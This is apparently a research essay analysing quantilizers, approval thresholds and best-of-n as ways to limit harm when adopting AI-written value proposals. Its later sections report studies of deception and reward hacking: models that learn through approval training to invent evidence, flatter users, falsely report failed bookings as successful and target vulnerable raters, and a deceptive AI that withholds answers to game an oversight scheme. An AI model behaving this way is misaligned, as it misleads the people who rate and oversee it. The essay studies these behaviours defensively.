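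The general bound, ε/q with ε at 0.001, gives the same figures. It is often loose for the total hidden harm, as in the five-draft example, but it is exact for drafts at the top of the ranking, because their probability of selection rises by the full factor of 1/q. Persuasion-optimized outliers are among these drafts because they score highly.

A quantilizer therefore dilutes outliers rather than filtering them out. It excludes bad drafts that score badly, but at q = 0.1 it makes a persuasive bad draft ten times likelier to be adopted than if people chose a draft at random. The chance stays low because the pool contains 99 other high-scoring drafts for each outlier. If outliers made up 10% of what the drafter writes, a 0.1-quantilizer would always adopt one.

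The dilution works because the quantilizer gives no extra weight to the very highest scores. Sriraman and Block illustrate this with a made-up case in which a tiny share of drafts has the best score and the worst quality. They compare the quantilizer with a rule from Huang and colleagues (2025), which weights each draft by how far its score exceeds a cut-off and so favors the outlier. In the five-draft example, with the cut-off at 7, D exceeds it by one point and E by three, so such a rule would adopt E 25% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer would adopt E 10% of the time, even if E scored 10,000.

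The limit on how likely an outlier can become therefore holds for any q and any distribution of scores, even when error is heavy-tailed. Under Kwa and colleagues' theorem, selection gains nothing as the threshold rises. That result still applies to a quantilizer when q becomes very small, but it concerns only how much selection improves quality.

### Drawing from a finite pool

A developer cannot list the whole base distribution, but can draw N drafts from it, score them, and pick one of the k highest-scoring drafts at random, with equal chances. If k is qN, rounded up if necessary, this procedure is a quantilizer in practice and has the same ceiling on expected harm.

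In Sriraman and Block's proof, each copy of a draft in the pool has at most a 1/k chance of adoption, because the rule either discards it or picks it with probability 1/k. Draft d appears N·B(d) times in the pool on average, so the probability of adopting it is at most N·B(d)/k, and the probability ratio is at most N/k. Rounding k up keeps this ratio at or below 1/q. With 25 drafts and q at 0.1, the limit 1/q is 10. Keeping three drafts gives a ceiling of 8.3, which is within the limit, while keeping two would give 12.5.

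The argument doesn't use the scores, so the ceiling holds whether a reward model, a panel of readers or a voting rule decides which k drafts survive, even if the ranking is badly wrong. The ceiling could be added to an existing system with little effort. In one of the Habermas Machine's 16-statement elections, a text as rare as E that always ranked first would win about 15% of the time. If the system instead picked at random among the top four, the ceiling would be 16/4 = 4 and the text's chance of winning would be about 4%.

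Duplicate drafts are easy to mishandle in this procedure. A thousand draws from the five-draft example put about 90 copies of D and 10 copies of E in the top 100. If a developer merged identical texts before the final pick, E would have an even chance against D, and its probability ratio would be 50 instead of 10. Grounded Constitutional AI merges similar candidates before scoring them. This is sensible for producing a short list of distinct principles, but it would undo a quantilizer's guarantee unless each merged candidate kept the combined weight of its members.

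The proof also requires each draft, taken alone, to follow the base distribution, though the drafts need not be statistically independent of one another. A drafter that sees how its earlier attempts scored and tries to beat them violates this condition, because the scores change the distribution its later drafts come from. The ceiling doesn't limit how far that distribution can move from the original.

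### The comparison with best-of-n

Best-of-n is the same procedure with k = 1, so its ceiling is n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact probability ratio for each draft, which is n·F^(n−1) when ties are negligible. F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than the draft. For n = 10, the ratio is 10 at the top of the ranking, 3.9 at the 90th percentile, 1 at about the 77th and 0.02 at the median.

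Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer thus have the same ceiling and treat the highest-scoring drafts almost identically. Their chances of adopting the one-in-a-thousand outlier are 0.996% and 1%, respectively. They differ further down the ranking, because 35% of the time none of best-of-10's ten drafts is in the top tenth and it adopts a lower-ranked one. If each draft's score is replaced by its percentile, from 0 to 1, Sriraman and Block's formulas give an average of 0.95 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 0.909 for best-of-10. The optimality theorem implies that the quantilizer's expected score must be higher, since both rules respect a ceiling of 10. In the five-draft example, the quantilizer averages 8.2 in score and 6.5 in true quality, against 7.8 and 6.1 for best-of-10.

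A quantilizer needs a large pool to reach the full average percentile of 0.95. With N drafts and k survivors, the average percentile is 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)). Quantilizing a pool of ten with one survivor is the same as best-of-10, but the two rules diverge as the pool grows. The table keeps q at 0.1 and assumes, as before, that one draft in 1,000 is an outlier that outscores all other drafts.

| Drafts in the pool | Average percentile, 0.1-quantilizer | Average percentile, top draft | Chance of an outlier, 0.1-quantilizer | Chance of an outlier, top draft |
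|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.946 | 0.990 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.9999 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

If we always choose the top draft, going from 10 drafts to 100 raises the average percentile of our choice by about 0.08, and further drafts add almost nothing. Meanwhile, the chance of choosing an outlier rises from 1% to near certainty as the number of drafts grows. With a quantilizer, extra drafts bring the average percentile closer to 0.95 without changing that chance.

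*Whether or Where?* explains why the danger of choosing the top-scoring draft can go unnoticed until the pool is large. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from above the 99th percentile about half the time, so selection depends heavily on how accurate the score is among the top 1% of drafts, which an overall check of the score barely tests. If the score is misleading only in the top fraction δ of drafts, the defect can change the winner's average quality in a pool of N drafts by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the quality range. For δ = 0.001, this limit is about 1% with ten drafts and 63% with a thousand. A developer who finds that quality keeps rising up to 50 drafts has therefore learned very little about what would happen with 5,000.

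The same work also measured how often selection makes results worse in real collections of AI answers, scored by existing reward models. Such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation, which is some reassurance about ordinary tasks. But those public collections held 32 answers per question, too few to reveal the kind of outlier at issue here. In a pool of 32, a defect confined to one answer in 1,000 could shift average quality by at most about 3% of its range.

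Best-of-n is still a reasonable rule when n is small and fixed. Sriraman and Block prove that if the goal is to pick a draft that is truly better than a random one as often as possible, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best any rule can do with the same samples and scores. They expect it to remain the standard method where performance doesn't need to hold up as the number of drafts grows. For value proposals the number probably would grow, because drafts are easy to generate and anyone who wanted a higher approval score could get one by asking for more drafts. With a quantilizer, asking for more drafts doesn't affect the risk, which the developer sets separately through q.

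The ranking of the two rules also depends on how one measures distance from the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer has a higher KL divergence from the base distribution (ln 10, or about 2.3) than best-of-10 does (1.4), and KL divergence is the measure Gao and colleagues used in their experiments. The quantilizer is about as far away as best-of-26, whose average percentile is higher, at 0.963. Best-of-n therefore achieves a higher score for a given KL divergence, while a quantilizer achieves a higher score for a given ceiling on the probability ratio. The ceiling is the better measure for rare, very harmful drafts, which barely affect KL divergence. For a mild error spread over many high-scoring drafts, the choice is less clear, and the quantilizer's theorem gives no reason to prefer it.

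### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound applies to the average harm across possible random choices, but a community that adopts values for an AI may make that choice only once. If the one-in-a-hundred outlier is chosen, the people involved bear its full harm, not a hundredth of it. The rule can't detect when this has happened, so the draft it picks still needs scrutiny. The bound also covers only a single use of the rule.

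Average harm can be large even when bad drafts are rare. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from language models, objects that the guarantee disappears if hidden harm has no upper limit. The inequality still holds, but it is useful only if the average harm from a random draft is finite and small. If one draft in 1,000 did a million units of harm, a random draft would do 1,000 units on average, and a draft chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer could do 10,000 on average. The chance of adopting the harmful draft would still be at most 1%, and people would have to decide whether that was acceptable for harm of that size.

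The bound is also relative, because it multiplies whatever risk the drafter already poses. It is therefore only as reassuring as the base distribution is safe. Carey says that a designer may leave something out of the score, provided that the demonstrations the system imitates get it right. For value proposals, this means that if readers miss an issue when they approve drafts, the drafter must usually handle that issue well without being selected for doing so.

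*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from this that when a language model is the base distribution, quantilizing reduces safety as fast as it raises capability, because it makes outputs more capable only by making them less typical. The post adds that the gain is small for the computation involved. (Choosing from the top tenth amounts to about 3.3 bits of selection.) One reply is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than an unrestricted optimizer, not safer than the generative model itself, in cases where the base distribution is safe and mild selection is enough. Both points seem right. Using a quantilizer is riskier than adopting a random draft, though it improves quality, and less risky than adopting the top draft of a large pool. The objection about computation matters less here, because a developer adopts a set of values far less often than a chatbot answers a question.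 Most of the effort would go into having people read and score the drafts.

The floor for true quality assumes that the score never underrates a draft. An underrated draft has a negative hidden cost, which can offset the hidden costs of other drafts in the average. Suppose that one draft in 100 is an outlier overrated by 9.9 points and that the other 99 are each underrated by 0.1. The average hidden cost of a random draft is then zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer adopts the outlier 10% of the time and has an average hidden cost of 0.9, which exceeds the bound of ten times zero. In Carey's extended version of the theorem, if the score can underrate a draft by up to u points, the bound on hidden cost rises by u(1 − q)/q, which is 9u at q = 0.1. If there is no limit to the underrating, only adopting a random draft has any guarantee. Underrating does not affect the limit on the chance of adopting an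 outlier, because a probability cannot be negative.

Sriraman and Block's results give another guarantee, which tolerates errors in both directions. Let m be the share of random pairs of drafts that the score puts in the wrong order, counting a pair as half if it is tied on one measure but not the other. Their lemmas imply that the draft a q-quantilizer adopts is truly better than a random draft with probability at least 1 − q/2 − m/q, if ties count as half a win. In the five-draft example, the score misorders only the pairs that compare E with another draft, so m is about 2%. At q = 0.1 the formula guarantees a win rate of at least 75%, and the actual rate is 86%. At q = 0.01 the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. However, the win rate counts a loss the same whether the adopted draft is slightly worse than average or disastrous.

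## What does an approval threshold guarantee?

A quantilizer always selects a draft, even when readers dislike every draft in its top fraction. People who have to ratify a statement of values may prefer to set a minimum level of approval, say seven out of ten, and accept a draft that reaches it. This threshold is easy to explain and guarantees that the adopted draft has at least that much approval. The threshold alone doesn't limit hidden harm, because that also depends on how they choose among the acceptable drafts.

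### Accepting what is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people seldom have the information or computing power to find the best option. He suggested that they instead look for an option whose outcome meets a threshold for being satisfactory, which he called the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might count any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. In 1956 he used the word "satisfice" for this behavior and contrasted it with "optimize".

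Simon pointed out that a satisficing rule doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. He addressed both problems by observing that people seem to consider options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one, and that their aspiration level falls when the search is hard and rises when it is easy. He conceded that when nothing fixes the order of search, as when a chess player considers possible moves, no theory could predict which satisfactory option the player would take.

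*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than 60 years of research on the idea. Satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when people know the relevant probabilities, but it can be highly effective when they don't. Choosing among value proposals is closer to the second case, since nobody knows how the errors in the approval score are distributed. But a single AI may write all the proposals and decide which acceptable one to present, which is not a problem a house seller has to worry about with offers.

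With the threshold at 7 in the five-draft example, C, D and E all pass. If the drafter may choose which of them to submit, it can submit E every time and still comply with the rule. E's probability then rises from 1% to 100%, even though 30% of what the drafter writes passes. A threshold of 4, which every draft passes, would also allow the drafter to submit E every time.

The drafter need not intend any harm. If it is unsure how readers will react, the draft with the highest expected approval is the most likely to pass the threshold. MIRI makes this objection in a general form, arguing that maximizing is a very effective way to satisfice, so an AI with a modest target might still build a maximizer to reach it. One suggested answer is that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing a decision to a maximizer is very unusual under the base distribution, a quantilizer will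 seldom do it.

A value proposal could be pleasant and sensible except for a clause telling the AI to adopt whatever principles win the most approval in future. A threshold would not stop a drafter from submitting this proposal. Random choice would limit the chance of adopting it, and the limit would be lower the more rarely the drafter writes such clauses.

### Adding random choice

Let p be the share of the base distribution B that clears the threshold. The satisficing rule in this setting adopts each passing draft d with probability B(d)/p and never adopts a failing one. A p-quantilizer does exactly the same, because it picks from the top fraction p of B in proportion to B(d). The passing drafts make up that top fraction, since each scores higher than every failing draft. No ties need splitting at the cut-off, because drafts with equal scores pass or fail together.

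The quantilizer's ceiling on probability and expected harm therefore applies, with 1/p in place of 1/q. The ceiling is 2 if half of all drafts pass and 1,000 if one in 1,000 passes.

Taking the first passing draft gives the same result if the drafts are independent. The chance that the first k − 1 drafts fail is (1 − p)^(k−1), and the chance that the next one is d is B(d). Adding up over every possible k gives

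B(d) · [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = B(d)/p.

Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option is also a quantilizer if readers see independent drafts in the order the drafter produces them. If someone first sorts the drafts from highest to lowest score, the rule becomes best-of-n.

Readers who stop at the first passing draft examine 1/p drafts on average, which equals the ceiling. More generally, suppose people examine independent drafts one at a time, stop at a point that depends only on what they have seen, and adopt at most one draft they have examined. The average number of times draft d turns up is B(d) multiplied by the average number of drafts examined, and people can adopt d only if it turns up. The ceiling is therefore at most the average number of drafts examined. Lowering the aspiration level after a run of failures, as Simon describes, shortens the search and so lowers this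 ceiling.

The next table applies different thresholds to the five-draft example. Guaranteed quality is the minimum implied by the quantilizer's bound. In this example, it equals the average score of the passing drafts minus 0.67/p.

| Threshold | Drafts that pass | Ceiling | Chance of adopting E | Average true quality | Guaranteed quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all | 1 | 1% | 4.95 | 4.95 |
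| 6 | B, C, D, E | 1.7 | 1.7% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 | C, D, E | 3.3 | 3.3% | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 8 | D, E | 10 | 10% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | E | 100 | 100% | 2.0 | −57 |

Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 triples the ceiling, and raising it from 8 to 9 multiplies the ceiling by ten. A developer couldn't tell from the approval scale alone that the second step is more dangerous, and would have to know how many drafts score above each level.

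Requiring approval from several groups can also make the passing share very small. Simon's version of the rule for group decisions counts an outcome as satisfactory only if it meets every member's minimum. Suppose ten groups must all approve a value proposal, and each independently approves half of all drafts. Only one draft in 1,024 then passes, so the ceiling is 1,024. Whether the extra groups make the outcome safer depends on what persuades them. A misleading draft that appeals to some groups and repels others will usually fail. But one that persuades every group by the same means will always pass, while nearly all honest drafts fail.

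### Drafters that choose what to submit

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a way to keep the choice random when an untrusted AI does the searching. The developer picks out a random subset of all possible texts using a hash function, which assigns each text a random-looking number. The AI must then submit a text from this subset that clears the threshold. If dangerous texts are much rarer than acceptable ones, a subset of the right size will probably contain acceptable texts but no dangerous ones.

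For example, suppose that a million texts clear the threshold, ten of them are dangerous, and the subset includes one text in 10,000. About 100 acceptable texts remain, and the chance that any dangerous text is among them is at most 10/10,000, or 0.1%, so even an AI that wanted to submit a dangerous text would usually have none available. If the subset is so small that only about one acceptable text remains, the AI has no real choice. Fischer notes that the procedure then approximates a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every text equal weight.

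Equal weight favors rare texts such as E, which makes it a questionable choice for value proposals. Fischer's method allows unequal weights, but the developer would have to supply them.

Fischer also warns against relaxing the constraint when the AI gives no answer, because a deceptive AI could withhold acceptable answers until the subset is large enough to contain a dangerous one. Relaxing a standard after failure is harmless when samples are independent, but it becomes risky if the drafter can decide what to reveal.

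A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* objects that many dangers are common among acceptable answers. The commenter imagines an AI's plan for curing cancer that passes every check but leaves a database with its default password, because nobody asked for the database to be secure. Fischer replies that such ordinary security failures are easier to prevent than sabotage by a superintelligent AI, but agrees that the method suits only goals that most acceptable answers would achieve safely. If nearly every popular value proposal omits the same important case, one picked at random will probably omit it too.

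### When nothing may pass

Readers have time for only so many drafts. In a pool of N independent drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When at least one does, a random choice among those that pass adopts d with probability B(d)/p, as before. Over all pools, including those that yield nothing, the probability of adopting d is therefore

B(d) · (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p.

The factor after B(d) is the unconditional ceiling, which never exceeds either N or 1/p. The table assumes that one draft in 1,000 is a persuasion-optimized outlier and that these outliers pass every threshold.

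| Share of drafts that pass | Ceiling once a draft has passed | Outliers among adopted drafts | Chance that a pool of 100 yields a draft | Ceiling over all pools of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 1% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 63% | 63 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 50% | 18% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 95 |

When 0.2% of drafts pass, half of them are honest and half are outliers, so half of all adopted drafts are outliers. A strict threshold has this effect because it rejects nearly all the honest drafts, as intended, but none of the outliers.

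The unconditional ceiling is lower than 1/p only because in some pools no draft passes. It describes the risk before anyone has seen the drafts. Once a draft has passed, the ceiling for the people about to adopt it is 1/p. The ceiling is also 1/p for a developer who draws a new pool whenever no draft passes. The unconditional bound on harm treats adopting nothing as harmless, which is reasonable only if the existing values can stay in force.

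Whether drafts are independent matters here, though it did not for a quantilizer. Suppose a drafter writes ten drafts at a time, and in one pool out of 1,000 all ten use the same good idea, so all ten are honest and pass. Outliers occur independently, in one draft out of 1,000. Each kind still makes up 0.1% of all drafts, but about 1% of pools contain an outlier and only 0.1% contain an honest draft that passes. About ten in every eleven adopted drafts are then outliers, instead of the half expected if honest passing drafts also occurred independently. The ceiling of N over all pools still holds, but the ceiling of 1/p does not.

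### Limiting both approval and harm

A quantile fixes how far the rule can multiply harm but not the level of approval, and a threshold does the opposite. Suppose readers in the five-draft example become stricter and take two points off every score. A 0.1-quantilizer still adopts D nine times in ten, though D's score has fallen from 8 to 6. A satisficing rule with a threshold of 7 used to adopt E one time in thirty, but now adopts it every time, because E, with a score of 8, is the only draft that passes. The most this rule can multiply harm has risen from 3.3 times to 100 times, although the threshold is still 7.

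A developer can limit both by adopting nothing when too few drafts pass. For example:

1. Draw 100 drafts and score them.
2. If at least ten clear the threshold, pick one of the passing drafts at random.
3. If fewer than ten clear it, adopt nothing.

By Sriraman and Block's argument for a finite pool, the rule makes no draft more than 100/10 = 10 times as likely, even if the drafts are not independent. Every draft it adopts also meets the approval threshold. If the ten highest-scoring drafts all pass, picking from only those ten keeps the same limit and gives higher approval on average.

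The drawback is that the rule often produces no result. If 20% of the drafter's texts pass, more than 99% of pools contain at least ten passing texts. If exactly 10% pass, only about 55% of pools do, and at the 0.2% in the table, almost none do. No rule could avoid this drawback entirely. If only 1% of drafts pass and the rule must always adopt one of them, passing drafts are 100 times as likely to be adopted as the drafter is to produce them, however the rule chooses.

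The ceiling of ten also applies to only one attempt. If 5% of drafts pass, about 3% of pools contain ten or more by luck, and a developer who kept drawing pools until that happened would multiply the probability of passing drafts by 20. Allowing at most three attempts would give a ceiling of 30. After a failed attempt, the developer would do better to change something, for instance by lowering the threshold, asking for different drafts or keeping the current values. Lowering the threshold until ten drafts in the same pool pass turns the rule back into a quantilizer, which keeps the ceiling but no longer guarantees the approval readers first demanded.

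### A margin below the best draft

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a different cut-off, which admits every option whose score is within a set percentage of the highest. In his sketches, which plot each option's score against its cost, most options have low scores and low costs. A smaller group has higher scores but still low costs, and a very small group has the highest scores and enormous costs.

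A good cut-off admits mostly the middle group. One that is too lax admits so many mediocre options that little improves, while one that is too strict leaves only the harmful options. Armstrong expected his variant to be too lax less often than a quantilizer, and too strict more often. In another of his sketches, high scores come only with serious harm, so the score is a bad guide and no cut-off helps.

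The variant tends to be too strict because it sets the bar by the top draft, whose score is the least trustworthy. In the five-draft example, a 20% margin admits D and E, since E's score of 10 puts the bar at 8. Without E, the top score would be 8 and the bar 6.4, which would admit C and D. If the scale had no upper limit and E scored 20, the bar would rise to 16 and only E would pass. In a pool of N drafts, an outlier that leads by more than the margin is chosen whenever it appears, so the ceiling is N, the same as for best-of-n.

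Armstrong thought his variant would work best when the score has a known maximum and at least one safe option is known to come close to it. Many similar safe options would then probably exist. Approval scales have a maximum, so the margin can be measured from the top of the scale instead of from the best draft found. This makes the variant an ordinary fixed threshold, with a ceiling of 1/p. Finding one sound proposal that people strongly approve of would be some evidence that p isn't tiny, but only if the drafter tends to write texts like it.

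### Thresholds on secondary goals

Researchers also use "satisficing" to mean setting thresholds on some goals while maximizing another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) introduces SITAlign, which steers a language model while it writes. At each step, the method favors next words that should lead to a high score on a primary goal, such as helpfulness. It also tries to keep the expected score on each secondary goal, such as harmlessness, above a minimum, and it penalizes KL divergence.

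To show that a minimum score can be enough, the researchers generated 20 answers per prompt with a small open model and scored them for harmlessness with a reward model. The scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so −12 could serve as a threshold.

The main experiments paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humor, and the quality of summaries with their faithfulness. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and a method's score was how often it won or tied. The researchers set the thresholds so that SITAlign won or tied half the time on the secondary goal. They compared it with a rival method that maximizes a weighted mix of both goals. SITAlign's helpfulness score was 22.3% better than the rival's when the secondary goal was harmlessness, and about 10% better when it was humor. The rival scored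 higher on the secondary goals. Raising SITAlign's thresholds improved its secondary scores only up to a point, while its primary scores fell.

These results support the idea that maximizing every goal wastes effort. They provide little evidence about persuasion-optimized outliers, because SITAlign still maximizes its primary score. If that score were approval, the method would favor draft E as long as E met the other minimums, and only the KL penalty would limit that preference. The thresholds also apply to expected scores, so an individual text can fall below them. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces the harm from over-optimizing a reward model.

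Reversing the roles would be more useful for value proposals. A developer could require a minimum level of approval and then rank the passing drafts by something else, such as experts' judgments of how each draft handles hard cases. A draft would then gain nothing from being more persuasive than the threshold requires. But maximizing the experts' score would risk the same kind of error in that score, and choosing at random among the experts' top tenth would bring back a quantilizer's limit, with a ceiling of 10/p relative to the original drafts. The minimum would need care as well. The check at −12 tested answers that a model ordinarily writes, and a cut-off that is reliable for those may fail when a drafter has learned to write texts that get past it.

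## What must be true of the source of the drafts?

Quantilizers and satisficing rules both limit harm relative to what the drafter would write anyway. If 1% of its drafts are manipulative, meaning they win approval by misleading readers, a 0.1-quantilizer adopts a manipulative draft at most 10% of the time. If 20% are manipulative, the limit is 200%, which rules out nothing. The limit is useful only when the share of manipulative drafts is smaller than q, or, under a satisficing rule, smaller than p, the share of drafts that pass.

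Good drafts must also be fairly common in the base distribution. A program that typed random letters would almost never produce a manipulative proposal or a readable one. Getting readable text from it would take a q so small that the ceiling of 1/q would be enormous. Making good drafts common can conflict with keeping bad ones rare, because developers usually make a language model write well by training it on people's approval.

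### Approval training as an earlier round of selection

The standard form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a language model toward answers with high scores from a reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when such training works perfectly and includes a penalty on KL divergence. If B(d) is the probability of draft d before training and s(d) is its score, the probability after training is

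B(d) · e^(βs(d)) / Z,

where β is the strength of the training and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Best-of-n also multiplies each draft's original probability by a factor that rises with its score. Training and selection are thus two ways of reweighting the same distribution.

Suppose the five-draft example describes a model before approval training. Training with β = 1 would raise the share of E, the persuasive but harmful draft, from 1% to 26%. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to the trained model would then always adopt E. In a milder case, the model learns only to imitate the winners of best-of-10. It then writes E 9.6% of the time, and a 0.1-quantilizer adopts E 96% of the time. The rule's guarantee still holds, because the quantilizer adopts E only 10 times as often as the trained model writes it, but this is 96 times as often as the model wrote E before approval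 training.

Shapira and colleagues proved that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with e^(βs) in the untrained model's answers. Because the exponential gives great weight to extreme scores, a few very highly rated answers can decide the outcome. The trait they studied was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Reward models often rated agreement above correction, and this changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tested. For value proposals, the counterpart would be a draft that flatters what its readers already believe. Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but using it requires someone to label which answers are sycophantic.

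### Evidence that approval training changes what models write

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the experiment, but the work was barely more correct. With a reward model built for the story task, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence.

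Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this result to errors in the set-up. During training, the reward model never saw the story, and the language model saw so little of it that it could not have worked out the answer to about 88% of the questions. When they repeated one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose above 70%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the tests with human readers. The original team replied that it had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check.

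The criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training, in which raters can often check an answer. But value proposals may be closer to the original set-up than to the corrected one, because readers can't look up what would happen if an AI adopted a proposal. Their approval has to rest partly on how convincing the proposal sounds.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-like chats, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and behaved well with everyone else. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking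 assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues note that a model can't target individual raters if it has no information about them. This suggests keeping information about the readers from the drafter, but then it is hard for the drafter to reflect their views. The Habermas Machine's drafter, for example, is given every participant's opinion before it writes.

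*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a much larger effect in two Llama models, which it compared before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. When the truth was unknown, the rate of deceptive positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the truth was negative, it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Both rates exceeded 10% even before training, so a 0.1-quantilizer would have given no guarantee against such claims.

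In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran the experiment most like training on the winners of a selection rule. Two open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the versions the majority preferred. The table shows how often another AI found certain flaws before and after this training, and adds the resulting ceiling for a 0.1-quantilizer.

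| Model and flaw | Share before | Share after | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misrepresented products | 0.91% | 1.43% | 9% | 14% |
| Llama, misrepresented products | 2.28% | 2.41% | 23% | 24% |
| Qwen, false claims in campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama, false claims in campaign statements | 5.08% | 6.41% | 51% | 64% |
| Qwen, false claims in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 17% | 40% |
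| Llama, false claims in social media posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 78% | 66% |
| Qwen, populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | none | none |

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and Llama's false claims in social media posts became rarer. But a change of one or two percentage points in the drafter changes the ceiling by 10 or 20 points. The gain in approval was also modest. When real people compared product descriptions from Llama before and after a variant of this training, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

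Picking the winner of two drafts can at most double the share of any kind of text. Qwen's false claims in social media posts rose 2.4-fold, so training on such picks may change a model's output more than the picking itself would. The counts are too small to be sure. If the model wrote one post for each of the 1,024 test articles, roughly 17 posts contained false claims before training and 41 did after.

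Training that rewards persuasion directly has stronger effects. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. The only substantial reward was the change in the juror's belief. With an initially skeptical juror, training raised the average shift in belief produced by the smaller model from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterward. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favor them over invention.

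Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent this. Explaining which methods were acceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. In some cases the model correctly listed the forbidden methods in its written reasoning, then used them in its answer. Subtracting a penalty for each forbidden method cut their use by more than half, but the juror's shift in belief then grew by only about a quarter. The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion, the more relevant problem for a written proposal.

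These studies used small models and, apart from the human tests, simulated raters. None involved value proposals. They give good reason to expect approval training to make misleading drafts more common, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often a particular drafter produces such drafts.

### Where the drafts could come from

Proposals that people write themselves are closest to the human-like actions that MIRI suggests as a base distribution. If the drafts came from people, the guarantee would compare the rule with adopting a random person's proposal. Few people can test thousands of versions of a text for approval, so outliers optimized to persuade should be rarer. But people write slowly, and they can organise to submit the same text. If a campaign supplied 10% of the proposals and its text scored highest, a 0.1-quantilizer would always adopt that text. Allowing one proposal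 per person makes such a campaign harder to run, but some people will still ask an AI to write theirs.

A language model pretrained to continue human text, with no approval training, can generate any number of imitations of human proposals. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting such a model to write as a good person with a given task. The model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an exceptionally capable author would improve the drafts, but also raise the chance that the model imitates a capable author with harmful plans. Some of the highest-scoring samples might even imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a good person. A pretrained model also writes less reliably than a tuned one, so a developer would need a smaller q to reach the same quality.

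A model tuned to be helpful writes better drafts on request, but its developer has already selected for responses that people approve of, often by methods outsiders can't inspect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this tuning. One shifted people's opinions by 8.6 points and the other by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the difference was 3.5 points, more than the researchers predicted from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power.

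The prompt matters too. In the same experiments, telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. A base distribution is therefore specific to a model, its prompt and its settings, and evidence that one combination is safe doesn't show that another is.

A developer could also prompt a tuned model to write in the voices of many different people. This should widen the range of views, but the drafts may all share the same habits because one model writes them.

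### Forty constitutions from six model families

Ricaud and Galushko (2026) show in *Can AI agents make law?* how much a base distribution can depend on the choice of model. They asked models from six families to draft a constitution for an AI nation in a virtual world. In each session, one model played a neutral secretary and five debaters, including a libertarian, a communitarian and an expert on digital rights. Half the sessions also had an authoritarian opponent called the Hegemon. The debaters proposed articles and argued over them, and the secretary wrote up the result. The 40 sessions produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in all.

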